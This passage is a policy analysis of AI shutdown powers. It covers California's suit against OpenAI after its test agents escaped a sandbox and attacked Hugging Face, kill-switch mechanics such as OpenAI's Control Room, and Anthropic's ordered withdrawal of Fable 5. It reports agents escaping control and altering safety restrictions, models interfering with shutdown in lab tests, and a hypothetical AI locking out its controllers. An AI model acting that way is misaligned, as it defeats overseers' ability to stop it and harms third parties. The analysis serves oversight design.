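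The complaint's title page cites two laws. The first is the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community as well as smells and noise. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts critical infrastructure and the public at risk. The second is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking it by telling the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control when it did not.

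Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also pointed to OpenAI's technical report and stronger safeguards and to the independent investigation, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

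The state still has to prove its allegations, and one is already in dispute. OpenAI says its own security alert on July 19 led it to discover what its agents had done, and that it then told Hugging Face. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters because the state cites late discovery as evidence of poor monitoring.

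The complaint's title page lists two laws, neither of which is SB 53, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and had been preparing to use California's new AI laws. Hirst and Hossain, lawyers who follow the state's AI rules, describe his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for that work. Lack of interest in the new laws therefore probably does not explain why the case relies on older ones.

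The older laws give California's attorney general more power than SB 53 does. SB 53 provides only for a modest fine, whereas a court hearing a nuisance claim can order a company to change how it operates. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to show that the breach meets SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations when a company has misled many people.

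The state could still use a breach of SB 53 indirectly to support its claim, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it sue over a business practice that breaks another law. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits when the policy is part of a company's published framework. The framework can also serve as evidence of what OpenAI told the public. When a watchdog group accused the company of violating SB 53 in February, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The new suit may end without a ruling on whether OpenAI had complied.

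For now, the case suggests that SB 53 is a weak way to change a company's conduct after a serious incident. It is weaker evidence about whether the law influences companies beforehand, since a prosecutor may choose older laws simply because courts know how to apply them.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the state could not get an adequate account of OpenAI's failures from the company, even after the most heavily publicized AI breach of the year. A law giving inspectors the right to see test logs would have made the state less dependent on OpenAI's cooperation.

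### The breach under SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act

SB 53 was in force during the breach, but the AI Kill Switch Act was only a draft. Suppose both had applied to OpenAI since January, and the Department of Homeland Security had issued the rule the Kill Switch Act requires.

| | SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use | Maintain the means to stop a model and suspend its users | Had a framework and could stop the tests, but left its reasoning monitors off |
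| During | Follow any commitment in the framework to stop | Obey an emergency order, if the department issued one | Stopped the tests about a week after the intrusion |
| After | Report within 15 days, if the event met the definition | Report within 15 days and obey any order, if the exclusion for testing did not apply | Disclosed its role two days after the alert and published a full report five weeks later |

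Before the breach, SB 53 required OpenAI's framework to address the risk that a model used internally would get around the company's oversight. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI therefore had a legal duty to plan for much of what happened, but the law did not require the plan to include monitoring of every test. Leaving monitoring off was a violation if OpenAI's framework promised to monitor every test, but probably not if it promised monitoring only for released products.

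It is also uncertain how far either law applied to the research model. Both laws set a minimum for computing power, one measured in operations and the other in dollars. OpenAI says the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives neither figure.

The bill may still apply to an unreleased model. A company qualifies by selling access to a covered system, but whether a system is covered depends only on the cost of its computing power. Once OpenAI qualified through its commercial models, it would arguably have needed the means to stop the research model too.

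OpenAI already had those means and began stopping the tests on July 19, but for more than a week it did not know that it needed to. A switch would have shortened the attack only if someone had connected it to an alarm. The breach therefore supports the prediction that AI companies will find it easier to stop a hosted model than to decide when to stop it. An emergency order would also have come too late, because the department could not have issued one until someone identified OpenAI's agents as the attackers, and by then OpenAI was already stopping them.

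SB 53 probably did not require an incident report after the breach, because nobody was reported hurt. The state may have a better case under the clause on deception, which does not require an injury. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI designed the July exercises to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception, and that the company's description of the incident as a "warning shot" is evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe, although escaping an environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

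The Kill Switch Act would have required a report by August 3, 15 days after the July 19 alert, but only if the breach was a "covered incident". The breach probably can't be shown to meet the bill's damage threshold, since OpenAI's account gives no figure for the losses. It fits better under "loss of control", because no one intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could object that solving the test was the goal it had set and only the method was unintended, but the bill lists altering safety restrictions without authorization as an example of losing control, and the agents did something very similar.

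The exclusion for red-teaming and "other structured testing" is the larger obstacle. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment. The environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet, so the later part of the attack was not red-teaming under that definition. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers tests outside the red-teaming definition, including those in which control has failed. It could point out that the test was still running and the agents were still trying to complete it.

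The better reading is that the attack on Hugging Face was a covered incident. The exclusion makes sense for failures that a developer deliberately provokes and contains, because having to report each one would discourage testing. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and its servers were in ordinary use. The exclusion also applies to the occurrence rather than to the models involved, and the occurrence was an intrusion into another company. Still, a company facing an emergency order and heavy daily fines would have a strong incentive to argue otherwise. Congress could settle the question by ending the exclusion once a system reaches a computer the developer has not authorized for the test.

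## Shutting down deployed AI in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI could stop its tests once it knew what its agents were doing. Stopping a model that customers already use is harder, because the model runs in many places, some owned by other companies, and people depend on its answers.

### Stopping a model step by step

A hosted model runs as many identical copies, each on a group of chips. Software sends each customer's request to an available copy. The quickest way to stop inference is to make that software refuse new requests. Operators can then shut down the programs that hold the copies, which also cuts off answers in progress.

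A shutdown order has to reach every data centre running the model, including rented ones. A developer that rents computers usually still controls the programs on them, and the data centre's owner can also stop those programs by cutting the network or the power. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to keep that ability. Copies that a cloud partner sells are harder to stop because the partner may run the model on its own servers for its own customers, and the developer may have to ask the partner to shut it down.

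Revoking access cuts off an account and leaves the servers running. Each customer's software sends a secret key with its requests, and the developer can cancel one key without affecting other accounts. But one account may serve thousands of people. If Northfork bought its agent from a software vendor that used a single key for all its customers, canceling that key would cut off every utility the vendor serves.

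Agents add another difficulty because they act between requests to the model. An agent requests an instruction, carries it out, reports the result and requests the next one. If the model stops responding, the agent gets no new instructions, but anything it has already started may continue, and a job may be left half done. Suppose Northfork's agent switches a neighbourhood from one power line to another by opening one breaker and then closing a second. If the developer stops the model between the two steps, the neighbourhood is left without power.

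The MuleSoft tool described earlier instead blocks the credentials that an agent needs to reach other systems. According to Axios, the company says its order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". That would stop the agent from doing more damage, but it would not close the second breaker, so somebody at Northfork has to decide beforehand which pairs of steps the control software must finish or reverse by itself.

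In some laboratory tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a shutdown switch should depend on computers and credentials that the model cannot reach. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. The article treats this as science fiction, but any switch that needed those passwords would fail if they were changed.

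The last step is to move whatever relied on the model to a backup, such as an older model, conventional software or people. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so Northfork would have to test the substitute on its breakers in advance. Some companies could not start a shutdown because they would not know the AI was running. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith says that larger companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on AI functions in their software.

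### Why nobody can recall released weights

All of these steps depend on someone controlling the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without any connection to the developer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developer can remove the file from its website and withdraw the licence, but neither step deletes existing copies or stops them from running.

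A government could still order individual companies to stop running the model, and the owners of large data centres could refuse to host it. These measures would work best against businesses that obey the law. The Center for a New American Security's proposed chips, which would not run without authorization, could also work against others, but only if they used the new chips. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* makes the related objection that a dangerous capability may already have spread by the time a government has the authority to halt it.

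A shutdown duty on the developer would therefore have no effect once an open model is released, so the decision that matters is whether to release it. A duty on Northfork to be able to disconnect its agent would still work equally well with an open or a hosted model.

### What OpenAI's 35 seconds covers

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system for tracking and stopping research work. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which is the most precise figure any leading developer has given.

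A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how OpenAI uses Control Room to stop a job. When a monitoring system flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. That software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of rechecking them for every request, so a job can continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

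The 35-second figure applies to research, such as training, testing and data processing, and not to ChatGPT or the service for outside developers. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI says ChatGPT and the developer service run on a more centralized system, for which it already has ways to withdraw a model and handle emergencies.

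The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to raise an alert and check it. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of the total. Monitoring probably also costs more than the shutdown mechanism, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work being monitored.

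Even 35 seconds can be a long time for an automated system. Knight Capital's faulty router made an average of about 52,000 trades every 35 seconds.

OpenAI's earlier automatic stop failed during the September escape, and the model ran for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks later, so Control Room is probably a response to that failure rather than the system that failed.

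| Event | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room, research only | Decision to intervene | No more model output | Up to 35 seconds | The company's own figure |
| OpenAI's September 2026 escape, research | Monitoring alert | Run ends | About two and a half hours | News report after the incident |
| Anthropic's June 2026 withdrawal, public models | Government letter arrives | Customers lose access | Within hours | Public event |

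OpenAI has not published any outside measurement of how long Control Room takes to stop a job. An outsider could measure this fairly easily by choosing a running job, ordering a stop without warning and recording when the last output appears.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning that it blocks all the research jobs it covers if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is sensible for research, where a false stop mostly just delays work. If a developer applied the same design to a public service, a fault in the switch could cut off every hospital and utility using the model at once, and an attacker would have a good reason to cause that fault. A public service needs a switch that still works when other systems fail, but whether the model should stop when the switch itself fails depends on what customers use the model for.

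Restarting can take far longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed each paused research job before letting it resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. Customers of a public model would care at least as much about that delay as about the first 35 seconds.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The best test so far of a government-ordered stop began at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department told the company to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

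CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The speed of the shutdown is good evidence of what a willing developer can do on a Friday evening. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a real emergency, because the engineers could use their normal tools. Nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems, and the models were not resisting.

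Customers got no notice, and NEPIC, a British industry group, published an article complaining that the order cut off the United Kingdom without warning. Even so, the disruption was probably smaller than it would be for an established model, such as one a utility had used for two years. The models had been available for only three days, according to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), so few companies could have rebuilt an important process around them. Anthropic's other models also kept running.

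The clause on employees exposed a problem that any shutdown law should avoid. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that export controls on a model's weights could block access for some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. An order to stop serving customers should let the developer's staff keep working on the model under supervision.

RANE (2026) reports that once Fable 5 returned, it would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. This is gentler than a shutdown and close to a graduated response, but it came after about two and a half weeks in which nobody outside the company could use Fable 5. Nobody has established whether the government would have accepted the fallback on June 12.

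*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for developers and their customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says companies now need to consider how they would determine their users' nationality. With better records, a company could cut off only users of certain nationalities next time, but keeping those records would mean collecting identity documents from many people who use chatbots for everyday tasks.

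### Why export law is a poor substitute for a statute

The government had not published its legal basis when Rozenshtein wrote, three days after the letter. He had in mind the Export Administration Regulations, which the department administers under a 2018 law. These export-control rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department had used similar letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Digital Applied names a section of the 2018 law, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), as the legal basis, though the department had not confirmed this.

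Export rules are poorly suited to hosted models. The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they stay on the developer's servers when a customer asks a question. The answers might count as technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack, but most would not. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein explains that the department would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, because Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers.

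The two sides disagreed about this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had uncovered a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had no stated standard for judging either account.

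An even more basic limitation is that export controls concern foreigners. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If a model were damaging hospitals in Ohio on behalf of an American customer, a developer with good nationality records could obey the same order and leave that customer connected. The June order therefore does not prove that the government already has an emergency power over AI.

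Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, draws the same conclusion. He says the government had to improvise with a trade tool that had no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic, the company the government acted against, also supports a power to block unsafe deployments if a transparent statutory process governs it. Neither defends the present arrangement, though they could easily disagree about where the threshold should be.

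The AI Kill Switch Act would at least define the incidents that justify an order and give the company a route to court. By Anthropic's account, the June technique had caused no known harm and the model had not escaped anyone's control, so the technique would be hard to fit within the bill's examples of such incidents. The bill might therefore have prevented the order that its sponsor cites as a reason to pass it. But unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, the Commerce Department could bypass the bill by sending another letter.

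### Who decides, and what goes off

The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether to use the switch, which settles one of the points that Klaassen and Frazier call unclear. It is vaguer about what the switch would turn off. Bhargava reads the bill as covering both developers and the large companies that build systems on their models, so the department might be able to choose between stopping one faulty product and stopping a model that hundreds of products use. The department should normally have to try stopping the product first.

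In response to worries about excessive use, Lieu says the bill's approach is to "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". That is a fair description of what he wants, and an order must be proportionate. But the department only has to consider most of the gentler measures when it writes its rule, and can decide not to require them. A company that has never built a way to slow its model down cannot do so in an emergency, even if ordered to. If the sponsors want restriction to come first, throttling and returning to an earlier version should be on the mandatory list.

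A separate objection is that a shutdown would be disruptive. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could interrupt daily work around the world and that organisations must have a plan for it. Lieu compares his bill to existing powers to recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports having a shutdown power, but shoppers can usually replace a recalled food with another brand the same day. Northfork cannot replace an AI agent that quickly, and the bill's duty to warn users "as far as practicable" does not provide it with trained operators.

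CyberScoop argues that Congress would alert attackers by announcing that American AI agents contain a built-in weakness. There is a real risk of an attack on the switch, but the announcement would add little to it, because news reports in June had already shown that Anthropic could turn off its models. The law would add more risk if it required every company to use the same design, because an attacker who found a flaw in one company's switch could then use it against all of them.

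The events of June strengthened the objection about political misuse more than any other. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. According to TechRound, the Pentagon had earlier tried to blacklist Anthropic, and a federal judge found that this was likely unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as vindication of the Pentagon's decision to expel the company. None of this establishes that the order was political, because a government hostile to a company can still be right about a security flaw. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls what followed a "fragile truce", an undesirable relationship between a safety regulator and a company.

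The sponsors' best reply is that a statute limits a power that officials will otherwise improvise. But the bill's limits work rather slowly. An order stays in force while the company asks for reconsideration and goes to court. The June withdrawal ended after about two and a half weeks, so an unjustified order could do most of its damage before a judge reviewed it. Congress could require written reasons on the first day and make an order expire after a week unless a court extended it.

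Open models complicate all of these objections. If companies came to fear sudden shutdowns, some would move their work to models they could download, which no developer could cut off. That may be good for a utility that wants a dependable agent, but it would leave more AI beyond the reach of any shutdown order, so a government that used such orders too readily would make them less effective.

Cost seems the least serious complaint. Bhargava expects some opposition because the functions are expensive to build into existing systems. But the bill's threshold of $500 million in revenue from the AI system excludes most businesses, and she says some customers already ask vendors for similar powers in their contracts. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill because no law guarantees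 that developers can stop a malfunctioning system. Lieu cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring the capability. Voters are likely to be more divided over who should be allowed to order its use.

### A shutdown duty that an outsider could check

A rule requiring a company to be able to shut down its model "promptly" gives an inspector little to test. A better rule would specify where the shutdown must work, how fast it must happen, how the company must prove that it works, and what happens to the people who were using the model. Specifying each of these requires information that only the company has.

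| Part of the duty | What the rule can fix | What only the firm's plan can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every server on which the developer or a partner offers the model to customers | An up-to-date list of those servers, partners and modified versions |
| Selective stops | Ability to suspend an account, disable a function, slow the model or restore an earlier version | Which accounts share a key, and which functions can be separated safely |
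| Time limit | Maximum time from alert to decision, and from decision to last output | Warning signs for this model, and who decides at three in the morning |
| Independence | Separate computers and credentials for the switch; no access for the model | A map of the systems that the model can reach |
| Drills | Unannounced tests at least once a year, with repeats after a failure | Which live tests would endanger customers |
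| Evidence | Timed records that the model cannot alter, open to the regulator | An explanation of each delay and what the firm changed |
| Fallback for users | Notice to customers; proof that critical ones can run without the model | The procedure, staff and safe stopping point for each task |

The shutdown duty should cover cloud partners, because otherwise the model could keep running on their servers. The developer's contracts would have to give it the right to order a shutdown there, and drills would have to include the partners' staff. The duty should explicitly exclude released weights, because otherwise a company could appear to have control over them that it has given up.

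Two time limits are better than one, because a single limit, like the one in the pipeline rule, can leave the slowest part unmeasured. For AI, the first limit could run from an alert on an agreed list to a recorded decision, and the second from that decision to the last output on any server. The first could be 30 minutes, based on OpenAI's August rules. The second could reasonably start at five minutes for a public service, because OpenAI's 35-second figure comes from research systems and stopping a public service may involve several companies. A regulator should shorten this second limit as drills show how quickly developers can stop their systems.

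A full drill on a model with hundreds of millions of users would cause the disruption that the rule is meant to limit. The regulator could instead pick a small random share of live servers each time, including some at a partner, and time how long they take to stop while requests move to other servers. When developers retire an old model, they can use its last day to practise a complete stop under real conditions with little added disruption, and to find out which customers ignored the notices.

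Records of shutdown drills should be detailed enough to show whether the alarm or the shutdown mechanism caused a delay. They should give the time of the first warning, the alert, the decision to shut down, and the last output at each site, and list any program that an agent left running. The company should store them where neither the model nor the team under test can edit them. A regulator should be more lenient when a company reports a failed drill and fixes the problem than when it hides the failure. Otherwise, companies will soon record only successful drills.

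The National Institute of Standards and Technology could write the common test methods. McEachran reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill from September 2026, would have the agency develop standards for controlling AI agents. For instance, a standard could define when output has stopped, so that two companies' shutdown times can be compared.

No standard could specify Northfork's next steps, so its own plan has to. The plan must record that the substation with the unreliable sensor needs a person on site before anyone disconnects the agent, and that the control software must finish any pair of switching steps already under way. It also has to give the shift supervisor a threshold for acting that she can recognise at six in the evening during a heat wave, such as three switching actions in ten minutes that no forecast explains. An inspector can't write that threshold, but he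 can ask to see it and run an unannounced test on an ordinary day, timing how long the operators take to start running the lines by hand.
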